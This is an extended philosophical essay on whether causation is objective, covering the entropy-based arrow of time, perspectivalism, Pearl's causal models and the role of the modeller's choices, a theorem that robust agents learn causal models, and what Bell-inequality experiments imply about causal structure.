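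Price and Weslake had already offered a possible answer, which is that a low-entropy past may help to explain why there are creatures who distinguish left from right, but isn't part of what "left" means. This is a fair warning against confusing a concept's origin with its content. However, the comparison fails in one respect, because a street without people would have no left side, while the sand on a beach without people would still carry traces of yesterday's tide and none of tomorrow's.

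In *The practical arrow*, Price argues that Ismael's explanation is still incomplete. Correlations hold in both directions of time, so he thinks the agent's orientation has to supply the difference between them. Suppose people who grew up in Berlin tend to crave doughnuts as adults. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the craving will still tend to follow, but if an experimenter induces the craving in an adult, a Berlin childhood no longer tends to precede it. Price says the correlation breaks on the past side because the deliberation takes place there.

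But a blow on the head that happened to produce the craving would break the correlation just as well, even if nobody had deliberated. The correlation breaks because something unconnected with Berlin comes in from the past side, such as deliberation or a coin toss.

### Three ways to depend on us

In the 2015 paper, Ismael distinguishes three ways in which a concept can depend on its users. In the first, words like "here" and "us" refer to different things depending on who says them. In the second, the dependence is hidden. "It is raining" is true or false only of some place, though no word in the sentence names one. The third kind is pragmatic. Facts about us explain why we have the concept, but they aren't part of what makes a claim true. People care about water because they drink it, but whether a lake contains water doesn't depend on people.

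Price compares "cause" with words like "foreigner" and "nearby". If the comparison holds, causal claims refer in part to the person making them. Ismael thinks the example of the reversed creatures doesn't establish this. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different substance, XYZ, fills the lakes and quenches thirst. Most philosophers responded that XYZ is not water, even if the inhabitants call it "water". Price's creatures might likewise use "cause" for a different relation.

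When Ismael asked students and friends outside philosophy what they would say about such creatures, they disagreed. She concludes that people have never had to settle the matter in ordinary usage. Anyone who can use "nearby" properly knows that it depends on where the speaker is, but people can use "cause" properly without knowing anything about entropy. She therefore classes causation's dependence on us as pragmatic.

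The other two kinds would threaten objectivity in her sense, because a claim about smoking and cancer would then be partly about the person making it. The threat seems fairly mild, since once we know which place someone means, whether it is raining there doesn't depend on them. A concept would pose a more serious threat if almost nothing of it remained without its users, and Ismael mentions the value of a dollar as an example. She puts spatial position at the other end of the scale and causation somewhere in between.

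This classification is about what the word "cause" means, but Ismael largely agreed with Price in 2015 about what the world contains. She compared causal direction with simultaneity, which physicists discovered to be relative to a state of motion, though nothing in the ordinary concept suggested it. On that view, the dependence between events has no direction until we choose what to hold fixed. By 2023, she regarded that view as misleadingly incomplete because it left out the asymmetry in the large-scale pattern of events.

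### Does the arrow come from our senses?

A further objection is that this large-scale pattern appears only under coarse-graining, and we may group microstates by temperature and pressure only because our senses respond to those quantities. Ismael admits that if we could group microstates however we liked, we could find a description of our own world in which entropy falls. Each "macrostate" would be a tangle of threads through the space of possible microstates, unlike anything we normally measure.

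She answers by asking which descriptions an agent inside the world could use. An agent needs physical sensors and something to act with. Evans and colleagues argue that these devices, and any machine that learns from them, must give off heat, so sensing, acting and learning must all run in the direction of rising entropy.

Ismael also argues that large-scale quantities are the useful ones. Once we know the macrostate of a system exposed to outside influences, knowing the positions of some of its molecules hardly improves our predictions. Any stray molecule from outside can upset a microscopic forecast, so to make a reliable one we would have to know everything that might interfere.

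She supports this with a model by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Sea moss could grow defensive spikes all the time, or only when it detects a chemical that sea slugs release. Suppose that slugs are present 20% of the time. Spikes are worth ten units when slugs are present, and going without spikes saves one unit when slugs are absent. Always growing spikes then gains 2 units on average (0.2 × 10), while never growing them saves only 0.8 (0.8 × 1). Responding to the chemical beats always growing spikes only if the chemical is more than 2.5 times as likely to be missing when slugs are absent as when they are present. The moss does better to ignore a less reliable cue, even if detecting it takes no energy. Ismael suggests that microscopic information would bring little or no benefit to creatures that already have large-scale information, and collecting it would use energy.

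This is a good answer to the objection that we just happen to have senses that show an arrow. It doesn't show that the microscopic description contains an arrow, and Ismael doesn't claim that it does. She compares our senses to an economist's way of looking at a city, which picks out a real pattern and ignores others that are equally real.

### Colour, temperature, "down" and "left"

On the colour model, things belong to the same category because we respond to them in the same way. A mixture of red and green light can look just like pure yellow light, though the two are physically different, and a creature with different eyes would have no reason to group them. Temperature is different, because an engineer who couldn't feel warmth would still need it to predict how a steam engine behaves. If macrostates were like colours, the arrow would mean little to anyone without our senses.

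Temperature, which is mind-independent but not fundamental, is therefore a better model for answering the objection about coarse-graining. If causal direction is like temperature, its absence from the microscopic description doesn't make it an artefact. But temperature has no direction, so we can't use the comparison to decide what to say about the reversed creatures.

The direction of "down" depends on where something is, not on who is looking. Someone doing a headstand still falls towards the ground, and so does a stone on an uninhabited planet. If causation is like "down", its direction follows the local entropy gradient. We and the reversed creatures would each be right about our own regions, but a visitor who kept using their home region's direction in the other region would be wrong. "Left", one of Price and Weslake's comparisons, changes direction when the person using it turns. If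 causation is like "left", its direction depends on the agent, whichever region they are in.

To choose between the last two models, we need observers whose orientation differs from that of their surroundings. Michael Dummett's intelligent trees, which can think but not act, are one example. In a passage Price quotes, Dummett imagines them watching a world where a sapling shrinks to a pip, and an apple rolls along the ground, gathers speed and leaps up onto a branch. The trees couldn't explain from earlier conditions why the apple started to roll, and would do better to explain events by what came afterwards. Dummett concluded that causal asymmetry is an objective feature of nature that mere observers could discover, though he thought their concept of cause would differ from ours. This supports "down", since the trees would find the direction of explanation running against their own sense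 of time.

In Price's case, agents act in a virtual world where entropy runs opposite to their own. He says their influence would run one way and the virtual world's thermodynamics the other, which supports "left". But Williams's window suggests that the mismatch would not last. Suppose a player moves one cup in a simulated kitchen where eggs unscramble, and the computer calculates each moment from the one before. The disturbance will spread in the player's direction of time, and before long the eggs will break as ours do. Her influence does run in her own direction, but her first action starts to reverse the direction of entropy in the virtual world to match. The direction of her influence also depends partly on the computer, because if the program calculated each moment from the one *after* it, moving the cup would change the kitchen's past.

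### Entropy relative to a subsystem

The "down" model assumes that each region has an entropy gradient, just as each place on Earth has a direction in which things fall. Carlo Rovelli has questioned this assumption. He suggests that entropy depends on the variables through which one physical system interacts with another, and that a world as complex as ours may contain variables for which the entropy gradient is reversed.

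A box of 100 numbered balls shows how this could happen. The balls move about at random and are always thoroughly mixed. At noon, 50 of them are in the left half. One device responds only to those 50, as a magnet responds to iron but not to wood. Noon is a very unusual moment for this device, because the chance of finding those particular balls all on the left is about one in a million billion. Over the next hour they spread out, and the entropy of the variables that affect the device rises. A second device in the same box responds only to the balls that will be in the left half at one o'clock. For that device, entropy falls during the same hour, even though the balls move in the same way for both devices.

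If our own entropy gradient were like this, the low entropy of the early universe would depend partly on how we are coupled to the universe. This would weaken the claim that agents found the pattern already there. But the pattern would still not be mental, since a device without a mind can respond to some balls and not to others. Physicists have kept the magnetic orientations of the nuclei in lithium fluoride crystals at a different temperature from the rest of the crystal for several minutes. Both temperatures are real, and which one an instrument registers depends on what it interacts with.

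I picked the balls in the example by looking at where they would be, but the known forces act on a few general properties such as charge and mass. A reversed agent in our world would also need a body that could find energy and store records using its own variables. Ismael says that physical limits on coarse-graining may rule this out, but she leaves the question open.

### Agreement and the word "objective"

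Evans and colleagues offer a kind of objectivity that doesn't depend on answering that question. Machines built the same way learn the same causal relations from the same system. Evans and colleagues define a causal perspective as a class of agents who agree in this way, and call causal relations objective within it. New instruments can widen a perspective, but on this view nobody can step outside every perspective. Agents in regions with opposite arrows would disagree about causes, which Evans and colleagues regard as a strength of perspectivalism.

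Agents built the same way may also share a mistake. Suppose every rover of a certain model has a lamp that warms the rover's thermometer. All the rovers will conclude that switching on the lamp warms the Martian air, and all will be wrong. A thermometer on a long pole would reveal the error. Evans and colleagues could say that a rover with the pole has a wider perspective, but the lamp wasn't warming the air before the pole arrived. So agreement among agents can be good evidence of a causal relation, but it can't make the relation hold.

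Some of the remaining disagreement is verbal, like a dispute over whether "down" is objective between people who agree about where things fall. James Woodward, Ismael and Price can accept the same account of which records exist on a beach, which conditions are independent and what would happen if someone raked the sand. One of them may still call the direction of causation objective because it is the same for every agent on our entropy gradient, while another may decline to call it objective because creatures on the opposite gradient would assign the opposite direction.

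A definition of "objective" would not settle the other disputes. If Maudlin is right that time has a direction of its own, either we or the reversed creatures are wrong about which events produce which. Whether anything in our world could live by a reversed entropy is a question about physics. Evans and colleagues also write that their account can do without human agents, but "not in the absence of any agent". Woodward can agree if they mean only that without agents nobody would describe the world in causal terms, but not if they mean that asteroids made no craters on the Moon before there were agents.

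## Do causal models describe the system or the modeller's choices?

Besides bringing an orientation in time to causal claims, people who build a causal model choose where the system ends and its surroundings begin, and which quantities to describe it by. Judea Pearl, whose notation distinguishes observing a barometer's needle from setting it, argued in a 1996 lecture that the choice of boundary gives causation its direction. He later printed the lecture as the epilogue to his book *Causality*.

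### Carving a piece out of the universe

Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, starts with a circuit of two components. One doubles its input X to give Y, and the other adds 1 to Y to give Z:

Y = 2X

Z = Y + 1

To find out what would happen if someone set Y to 0, we delete the equation for Y, write Y = 0 in its place and get Z = 1. But we could also describe the circuit's normal behaviour like this:

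Y + Z = 4X + 1

2Y + Z = 6X + 1

These equations have the same solutions as the first pair, but neither is "the equation for Y", so we can't tell which one to delete. Pearl concludes that, besides its equations, a causal model needs a boundary between what is inside the system and what is outside. It also needs the assumption that each equation describes a separate mechanism, which could change while the others stayed the same, and interventions, which replace one of these mechanisms.

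Pearl then imagines Russell objecting that there is only one model of the world, made up of all the equations of physics. Pearl accepts this, and agrees that causation disappears if a model includes the entire universe, because nothing remains outside to intervene on it. But scientists rarely study the entire universe. They choose a piece of it and summarise the rest as boundary conditions, and Pearl thinks this choice creates the asymmetry between cause and effect.

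Pearl's example is a drawing by Descartes of a person whose hand and eye form a single system. If we study the object the person is looking at, the hand's movement changes the angle of a ray of light. If we study the brain instead, the ray of light makes the hand move. He concludes that "it is the way we carve up the universe that determines the directionality" of cause and effect.

The drawing example supports a weaker conclusion. The hand's movement changes the light that reaches the eye a moment later, and that light then affects the hand's next movement. Once we add the times, both arrows belong in the same model, and neither reverses the other. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) makes a similar point about feedback in physical systems where influences take time to travel. A causal loop among variables at a single instant appears only because the model leaves out time.

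The claim about the whole universe is harder to answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Pearl defines an intervention mathematically as a change to the equations, which doesn't require anything outside the model. A cosmologist can change the density of matter in the early universe on paper and calculate a different history, though nobody could actually make the change. But this doesn't restore the direction of causation, because with deterministic laws the cosmologist could equally change the present state on paper and calculate a different past.

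### Outside and inside

Modellers call a variable *exogenous* if its value comes from outside the model and *endogenous* if the model's equations determine it. *Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013) explains why they need this distinction. There are often fewer equations for a system's mechanisms than variables, so the equations have no unique solution until someone decides which variables to set from outside. That decision depends on where the modeller draws the model's boundary and on what people can manipulate. A variable that is exogenous in a small model may be endogenous in a larger one.

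Some choices are still better than others. Pearl describes economists who want to know what a new tax rate would do. A government that is considering the change can treat the rate as exogenous. But the economists' data come from years when governments raised and lowered taxes in response to economic conditions, so in those years the rate was endogenous. Suppose governments usually cut taxes when unemployment was about to rise. An economist who treated the past rates as exogenous would conclude that tax cuts cause unemployment. Treating them that way would be a mistake about how governments had behaved, not just an unusual choice of boundary.

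### One resistor and two power supplies

Ohm's law relates the voltage V across a resistor, the current I through it and its resistance R:

V = IR

Suppose one power supply holds the voltage at 10 volts and another holds the current at 2 amperes. If we connect a 5-ohm resistor to each, the readings are identical, so we can't tell the circuits apart by watching them. They behave differently when we replace the resistors with 10-ohm ones.

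| Supply | With 5 ohms | With 10 ohms |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the voltage at 10 V | 10 V, 2 A | 10 V, 1 A |
| Holds the current at 2 A | 10 V, 2 A | 20 V, 2 A |

Doubling the resistance halves the current in the first circuit but doubles the voltage in the second. The same equation is compatible with two causal models, and the power supply determines which is correct. Someone who treated the current as fixed in the first circuit would predict a reading of 20 volts, but the meter would show 10.

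Woodward thinks the relationships in a causal model should be *invariant*, meaning that they still hold when other conditions change. In the first circuit, I = 10/R holds for any ordinary resistor. V = 2R was also true when the resistance was 5 ohms, but it fails when someone changes the resistance.

Kalinin adds that an intervention gives a law like Ohm's a causal direction only if it specifies both what someone fixes and what responds. "Double the resistance" is incomplete until we add whether the current or the voltage will change. Choosing what to calculate is different. An engineer can use Ohm's law to work out which resistor would give a current of 1 ampere, but that doesn't make the current a cause of the resistance. Hausman similarly notes that the resistance explains the current, but not the other way round. The current's lack of effect on the resistance is only a first approximation,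 because a strong current heats a lamp's filament and raises its resistance.

johnswentworth (2019) discussed this example with other users of the forum LessWrong in *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* One objected that a current supply is usually a voltage supply with a feedback device. When the resistance doubles, the current starts to fall, and the device raises the voltage until the current is back at 2 amperes. On this view, voltage really causes current in both circuits. Another user replied that a voltage supply is an idealisation too, since it can't maintain its voltage if the load draws too much current. A third pointed out that some pumps deliver a constant flow and others a roughly constant pressure because of how they are built, without any feedback.

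The objection shows that the correct arrows depend on the timescale. Over a few milliseconds, the current affects the voltage through the feedback device and the voltage affects the current. Over a minute, the current stays at 2 amperes and the voltage depends on the resistance. A modeller can choose either timescale, but the circuit determines which arrows are correct for each, even with no person present. If someone left it in a forest, as johnswentworth suggests, animals might knock the supply's knob and temperature changes might alter the resistance.

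This answers Pearl only in part. It shows that modellers can't draw arrows however they like, even when their equations are correct. But saying that a supply "holds" the voltage at 10 volts is itself a claim about what would happen if the resistance changed. One LessWrong user objected that unless someone actually changes the resistor, the argument explains one such claim by another. Johnswentworth accepted that these claims belong to our model of the world, but replied that a useful model has to fit the world, which greatly limits the choice of model.

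A stronger reply is that the two supplies differ in their wiring now, even if nobody ever changes a resistor. That difference doesn't depend on anyone's interests, and it explains why the circuits would respond differently. Pearl could still answer that a complete physical description of the circuits and everything around them, including the person with the spare resistor, would again contain only equations.

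### Which cholesterol?

Some choices of variable leave a causal question without an answer. The philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines use the example of total cholesterol, which includes both low-density (LDL) and high-density (HDL) cholesterol. Suppose, for simplicity, that every ten extra units of LDL add one percentage point to the risk of heart disease and every ten extra units of HDL subtract one. The effect of raising someone's total by 20 units is then undefined until we specify how much of the increase is LDL and how much is HDL.

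Adding 20 units of LDL would raise the risk by two points, adding 20 units of HDL would lower it by two points, and adding ten units of each would leave it unchanged. All three changes raise total cholesterol by the same amount, so "Set total cholesterol to 190" doesn't describe a single intervention. A trial of a diet that raised LDL would make total cholesterol look harmful, while a trial of a drug that raised HDL would make it look protective. Both trials could be properly randomised, and their results would conflict only if the researchers described them as effects of total cholesterol.

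Temperature also summarises many smaller quantities, but it doesn't have this problem in ordinary conditions. The molecules in a sealed box can have a temperature of 300 kelvin in countless ways, almost all of which give the same pressure. Weinberger and colleagues include such "unambiguous" interventions among the features of the world on which causal reasoning depends. A modeller can choose whether to use a variable such as temperature or total cholesterol, but not whether different ways of setting it will have the same effect.

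### Influences that nobody can switch off

Pearl's interventions are *hard*, meaning that they cut a variable off from all its usual causes. Physics doesn't always allow this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, for example, that nobody can turn off Newtonian gravity. If a causal claim required that a hard intervention be possible, many ordinary claims about falling bodies would be difficult to defend.

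A *soft* intervention adds a new influence on a variable and leaves its existing causes in place. The new influence must be independent of those causes. Suppose we drop a one-kilogram ball with a small thruster attached and toss a coin to decide whether the thruster pushes upwards with a force of 5 newtons. Gravity pulls the ball down with about 10 newtons each time. The ball accelerates downwards at about 10 metres per second per second when the thruster is off and 5 when it is on. This shows how changing the total force changes the acceleration, without interrupting gravity.

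The experiment doesn't directly show what the ball would do without gravity. To work that out, we need a theory of how forces combine. Pearl thinks a good theory gives us this kind of knowledge even about things we can't control. The theory of gravitation lets us predict how the tides would change if a meteor hit the Moon, or if gravity suddenly became half as strong. Weinberger and colleagues likewise think it makes sense to ask how the mass of a proton would change if someone altered the mass of one of its quarks, though no human could do that.

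Philosophers still disagree about whether to define causation by hard or soft interventions, and about whether an intervention has to be possible. Someone who requires hard interventions that are possible will find fewer causes in physics than someone who accepts soft ones, even if they agree about how objects move.

### New variables, new arrows

Adding a variable to a model can also change its arrows. A model with only two variables might have an arrow from smoking to cancer. If we add tar in the lungs, and smoking causes cancer only through tar, the direct arrow disappears and two others replace it:

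smoking → tar → cancer

This change is harmless, because both models imply that reducing smoking would reduce cancer. Whether a cause counts as "direct" depends on which other variables the model includes.

Redefining a variable can remove a causal connection. Suppose a pontoon floats on a reservoir, with its deck half a metre above the water. If the reservoir rises by a metre, the deck does too, so the water level affects the deck's height above sea level. But it doesn't affect the deck's height above the *water*, which is still half a metre. A causal model of the pontoon therefore has an arrow from water level to deck height if it uses the first height, but not if it uses the second. The two models don't contradict each other, because they measure the deck's height from different points, and anyone who knows the water level can convert one height into the other.

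A model also depends on what we hold fixed. Ismael, in *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, points out that we could treat a car engine as a set of moving parts held in a particular arrangement, or as a mass of metal and rubber that could be arranged in any way. We can sensibly ask how the engine's output depends on its input only if we assume the parts stay together. Even the connection between air temperature and the mercury in a thermometer disappears if we don't hold enough of the thermometer fixed.

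Ismael therefore thinks that the existence, strength and direction of an influence all depend on the choices that define a model, though the facts are objective once we have made those choices. This seems right about existence and strength, as the thermometer shows, but less convincing about direction. Someone who treated the mercury as exogenous could write an equation for the air temperature, but squeezing the mercury up the tube would not warm the air.

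### Rules for the parts and laws for the whole

Suppose one motor in a washing machine drives a fan and a pump, and gears keep the fan turning exactly three times as fast as the pump. The faster they turn, the faster the water drains. The pump might be draining the water, or the fan might, or the motor might be opening a separate valve.

An equation could correctly predict the state of a whole machine at every moment without showing whether the machine's fan drives its pump, because the two speed up and slow down together in all the equation's solutions. A mechanic could find out by disconnecting the fan, but the equation describes only the assembled machine.

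In *Causal Content and Global Laws*, Ismael uses an example with this structure to argue that a law for a whole system can contain less causal information than the rules for its parts. We learn how a pump works by varying its input freely. Once the pump is installed in a machine, the other parts restrict that input, and we can't learn from an equation for the whole machine what would happen without the restriction. Different combinations of parts could produce the same overall behaviour but respond differently to a repair.

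Ismael thinks Russell went wrong by looking for causes in a law that describes how the entire universe changes. Scientists discover such a law by isolating small systems in laboratories, learning how these respond when something outside them changes, and combining the results. Engineers can predict the behaviour of a bridge unlike any built before in the same way. Ismael concludes that the rules for parts are more basic than the laws for the whole. She quotes Pearl's remark that causal relationships are "the fundamental building blocks both of physical reality and of human understanding", and says she has come to think the same of mechanisms. Pearl's remark is consistent with his carving argument if people choose the boundary of a system but don't create the mechanisms inside it.

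Ismael considers the objection that if the laws of physics allow parts to combine in any way, they also allow a washing machine with its fan disconnected. The laws that describe every possible universe would then contain the information that was missing from the equation for one machine. She replies that physicists count these other arrangements as possible *because* they already know the rules for the parts. This is a good account of how we acquire the knowledge, but she concedes that the information is available in physics, so her reply doesn't prove that the parts are more fundamental than the whole.

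Focusing on parts of the universe allows for interventions, but it doesn't give causation a direction. Newton's rule for two colliding balls is as symmetrical in time as his laws applied to the whole universe. Ismael's later explanation of the direction depends on the low entropy of the early universe. This is a fact about the whole, so it fits awkwardly with her suspicion of explanations based on laws that apply only to the universe as a whole. She can avoid a contradiction by treating that low entropy as an initial condition rather than a law.

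### Would successful agents agree?

In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), the computer scientists Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that if an agent's decisions stay close to the best possible across a large enough range of interventions on its environment, one can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from those decisions. The closer the decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model. This limits how much agents' models can differ if the agents all do well in a changing world. We might expect no such limit if causal models mainly reflected their makers' preferences.

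The barometer can illustrate the main idea of the proof. Suppose an agent wins a point whenever it correctly predicts whether there will be a storm, and it knows about every intervention. We pin the needle at "low", which leaves the chance of a storm at 18%, so the agent predicts no storm. Now we add an imaginary machine that forces a storm with probability q. The chance of a storm becomes

q + (1 − q) × 0.18

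The best policy is to start predicting storms when the chance of a storm reaches one half, which happens when q is about 0.39. If we see a perfect agent change its prediction at that point, we can work out the 18% from it. The agent will change at the same point if we pin the needle at "normal". But if we set the air pressure to normal, the chance of a storm without the machine is only 5%, and the agent won't change until q is about 0.47. If we set the pressure to low, it will predict a storm even without the machine. We can therefore tell from its decisions that pressure affects storms and the needle doesn't.

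An agent that had learned only the correlation between the needle and storms would fail this test, because it would predict a storm even when we had pinned the needle low. So an agent that has to cope with many such changes needs causal information, whatever form it stores that information in.

The 2024 theorem covers tasks in which the agent's decisions don't affect what it is trying to predict, such as betting on the weather. In 2025, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues proved a related result for agents that do change their surroundings. They showed that an agent that can reliably achieve a wide range of goals requiring many steps must have learned to predict what each action will lead to in each situation. This knowledge doesn't have to include which features of a situation cause which others.

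Richens and Everitt assume that the environment already has a causal structure. They begin with a set of variables, a graph of arrows between them and interventions on the mechanisms that the arrows represent. Their theorem therefore can't show that the world contains causes, and a perspectivalist could welcome it as an explanation of why agents need causal concepts. The theorem also concerns agents facing interventions on the same variables. But one agent might predict the pontoon's height above sea level and another its height above the water. Both could be right after every change in the reservoir, though only the first would need an arrow from the water level to the height it predicts.

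## What do quantum experiments say about causal structure?

A modeller who picks suitable variables can usually draw a causal graph that fits the data for barometers, power supplies and pontoons. The same approach fails for some pairs of particles, however many unobserved variables the modeller adds. The physicist John Bell proved the first version of this result in 1964, and physicists still disagree about what it means for causation.

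### A game for two photons

Alice and Bob play a game in laboratories so far apart that light can't pass from one to the other during a round. A source between them sends one photon to each. Each player tosses a coin to choose setting 0 or 1 on a polarising device, which gives the result 0 or 1. They win if their results are the same, unless both chose setting 1, in which case they win if their results differ.

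Suppose the photons leave the source with shared instructions. Alice's photon will give the result A₀ for setting 0 and A₁ for setting 1, and Bob's will give B₀ or B₁. To win with every combination of settings, the instructions would have to satisfy

A₀ = B₀, A₀ = B₁, A₁ = B₀, A₁ ≠ B₁

The first three conditions make all four results equal, which contradicts the fourth. Any set of instructions therefore fails for at least one of the four combinations, so the players can't win more than 75% of rounds in the long run. Varying the instructions at random doesn't help, because the success rate is then an average of rates that are all 75% or less. Such a limit is called a *Bell inequality*.

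The players do better if the photons are *entangled*, meaning that their joint quantum state can't be split into a separate state for each photon. With a suitable state, the results agree with probability cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the two devices. Alice's settings can be 0° and 45°, and Bob's 22.5° and −22.5°. In three of the four combinations the angle is 22.5°, so the results agree, and the players win, about 85% of the time. When both players choose setting 1, the angle is 67.5° and the results agree only about 15% of the time, so the players again win about 85% of rounds.

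Experimenters have beaten the 75% limit many times, and since 2015 they have done so with the main loopholes closed. But the players can't use the correlation to communicate, because each sees equal numbers of 0s and 1s whatever the other does. The correlation appears only when they compare their records.

### Three assumptions that can't all be true

Wiseman and Cavalcanti (2015), in *Causarum Investigatio and the Two Bell's Theorems of John Bell*, trace the conflict to three assumptions about causes:

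- **Relativistic causality:** an event's causes all lie in its past light cone, so no influence travels faster than light.
- **Free choice:** the settings have no causes among the other events in the experiment, and no causes in common with them.
- **Reichenbach's principle:** if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have common causes that screen them off from each other.

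If all three were true, Alice and Bob could win at most 75% of rounds. Neither player's setting or result could influence the other's, so whatever correlated their results would have to come from their shared past, as the instructions do.

People who give up relativistic causality say that what happens in one laboratory influences the other faster than light. In the best-known theory of this kind, developed by Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, every particle always has a position, and a wave that depends on all the particles together guides its motion. Wiseman and Cavalcanti call supporters of this option "realists" because these supporters insist that correlations need an explanation. Tim Maudlin is one of them, so he accepts a preferred way of dividing spacetime into moments.

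Giving up free choice leads to *superdeterminism*, the view that something in the past influences both the coin tosses and the photons in just the way that produces the quantum results. Wiseman and Cavalcanti find this about as plausible as "ubiquitous alien mind-control". If it were true, a randomised drug trial would also be worthless, because the coin tosses that assign patients to treatments might be connected with the patients' health.

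The third option is to weaken Reichenbach's principle, which claims that the correlated events have a common cause and that this cause screens them off. Operationalists, who think that a physical theory should tell us what to expect from laboratory procedures, can keep the first claim and drop the second. Together with free choice, the first claim implies that if an event is correlated with someone's free choice, then the choice is among the causes of that event or of others correlated with the choice. Operationalists therefore still have a concept of causation, but it centres on agents.

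Wiseman and Cavalcanti also assume that each measurement has a single real result, which is not true in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, and that causes come before their effects. Rejecting either assumption is another option.

### An influence that never shows

In *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, Wood and Spekkens (2012) start with the statistics and ask which causal graphs could produce them, as an epidemiologist might. They assume the causal Markov condition, which requires the graph's arrows to account for every correlation, and faithfulness, which rules out causal connections that go undetected because their effects cancel exactly.

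Let S and T be Alice's and Bob's settings, and A and B their results. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. S is independent of T and of B, and T is independent of A. By faithfulness, there is no causal connection within any of these pairs.
2. A can't influence B. Alice's setting is connected with her result, so the influence would make S correlated with B as well. For the same reason, B can't influence A.
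3. But A and B are correlated, so they must have a hidden common cause, λ.
4. This leaves the graph S → A ← λ → B ← T, or one in which a setting and the result beside it share a cause.
5. Every model with such a graph obeys the 75% limit, and the photons don't.

A classical causal model of the experiment therefore has to include an exact cancellation, and the alternative is to give up the causal Markov condition. Many standard programs for finding causes would miss this problem because they check only which variables are independent, and weaker correlations that shared instructions can explain have the same pattern of independence. Given the photon data, such a program may return the graph in step 4, although no model with that graph can produce the data.

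A simple model shows what kind of cancellation is necessary. Suppose the source tosses a hidden coin for each pair. Alice's result is whatever the coin shows. Bob's is the same unless both settings are 1, when it is the opposite, so Alice's setting influences his result faster than light. The players would win every round, and a little added noise would bring their success down to 85%. As long as the coin is fair, Bob sees equal numbers of 0s and 1s whatever Alice does. But suppose the coin shows 1 on 60% of rounds. Without the noise, when Bob uses setting 1, his result will be 1 on 60% of rounds if Alice uses setting 0 and on 40% if she uses setting 1. She could then send him a message faster than light, so the influence stays hidden only if the coin is exactly fair.

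Exact or nearly exact cancellation isn't always suspicious. Hot weather warms the body, but it also makes people sweat, which cools them. Someone with records of only air and body temperature might conclude that the weather has no effect on the body. The two effects largely cancel because the body regulates its temperature. This cancellation is imperfect, and an investigator can interrupt it. In extreme heat, or after taking a drug that prevents sweating, a person's temperature rises with the air temperature.

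Nobody has found a comparable way to expose a hidden influence between the photons, and quantum mechanics implies that no such way exists. Adlam (2022) makes the same contrast in *Is There Causation in Fundamental Physics?* A small change in the conditions reveals two ordinary influences that happen to cancel, but nothing anyone can do to the photons will make them carry a signal.

The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested a process that might play the same role as sweating and explain the cancellation. In his version of the de Broglie–Bohm theory, particles could originally have had any distribution of positions, but they have long since settled into an equilibrium in which the influences cancel. However, Wood and Spekkens point out that a system never reaches perfect equilibrium in a finite time, so small deviations could in principle carry signals faster than light. The theory will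 not appeal to anyone who thinks the laws of physics forbid such signals.

### Influences from the future

Huw Price, the physicist Ken Wharton and the philosopher Peter Evans have explored a different explanation, in which Alice's choice of setting influences the photons at the source, before she makes the choice. Their state then influences Bob's result in the ordinary way. The influence runs back along the path of one photon and forwards along that of the other, so neither step is faster than light. Price builds such a model by taking a superdeterministic one and reversing the arrow from the hidden state λ to the setting S. The correlation between the photons and Alice's coin is then no longer a conspiracy, because her setting is one of the causes of the photons' state.

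Perspectivalists find this idea more natural than most people do. On Price's account, an agent has to treat something as fixed only if she could find it out before choosing. Alice can't discover the photon's hidden state without disturbing the photon. If she could, she could then choose a setting that would not have led to that state, and the theory would contradict itself. Price also thinks that the one-way dependence we see around us comes from agents and large-scale statistics, neither of which applies to a single photon in flight. He therefore sees little reason to say that a photon between two polarising filters depends only on the first filter.

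Wood and Spekkens reply that reversing the arrow doesn't remove the problem of cancellation. The graph now contains the chain S → λ → B, so Alice's setting should be correlated with Bob's result, and she could send him a signal unless the model's probabilities cancel that correlation exactly. They also doubt that this proposal differs much from an influence that travels faster than light. The graph would be the same wherever in spacetime the intermediate event occurred, and they call its location "mere window-dressing". Their theorem doesn't cover models with causal loops, which some accounts of backward causation may include.

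Wharton and several colleagues answered by examining a model with backward causation. They varied its one free parameter and found that a symmetry of the model still kept Alice from signaling to Bob, even when the model's other predictions departed from quantum mechanics. Physicists don't usually treat the consequences of a symmetry as coincidences. For example, when two skaters at rest push off from each other, their momenta cancel exactly, and nobody suspects that the values were adjusted to make this happen. Evans similarly argues that a violation of faithfulness is acceptable if something keeps the cancellation stable.

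This is a good reply to the general objection. People assume faithfulness because exact cancellations are usually flukes, and a cancellation that follows from a symmetry isn't a fluke. But the models so far deal mostly with simple cases such as a pair of photons, and a complete theory would need a symmetry that holds in every case. Someone who believes in faster-than-light influences could also give the same reply, so it removes an objection to backward causation without providing evidence for it.

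### Changing the common cause principle

The event that produces the entangled pair can't be the common cause of the two results in a classical causal model, though it seems the obvious candidate. The source prepares the same quantum state in every round, and a variable that never changes can't make two others vary together.

*Quantum causal models* avoid this by changing what the graph represents. In a version by Jonathan Barrett, Robin Lorenz and Ognyan Oreshkov, which Adlam describes, each point of the graph is a place where someone could act on a quantum system, with one system coming in and another going out. An arrow means that a system going out at one point can influence what comes in at another. A quantum Markov condition requires the whole process to be a product of separate pieces, one for each point. This resembles the classical condition, under which the joint probability of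 all the variables is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes.

In such a model, the graph of the photon experiment has arrows from the source to each laboratory and none between them. No influence travels faster than light or backwards in time, and no influences have to cancel each other out. However, the common cause no longer screens off its effects from each other. Once we know whether the food was bad, the two actors' illnesses are no longer correlated, but the photons remain as strongly correlated as before even when we know the full quantum description of their source.

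How much these models explain is therefore debatable. Adlam thinks they are useful descriptions of laboratory procedures. For example, a physicist can use them to check from the statistics whether a quantum circuit is connected as intended. But she argues that all we learn from them about Alice and Bob is that someone can produce the correlations by preparing an entangled pair in the past of both measurements, which we already knew.

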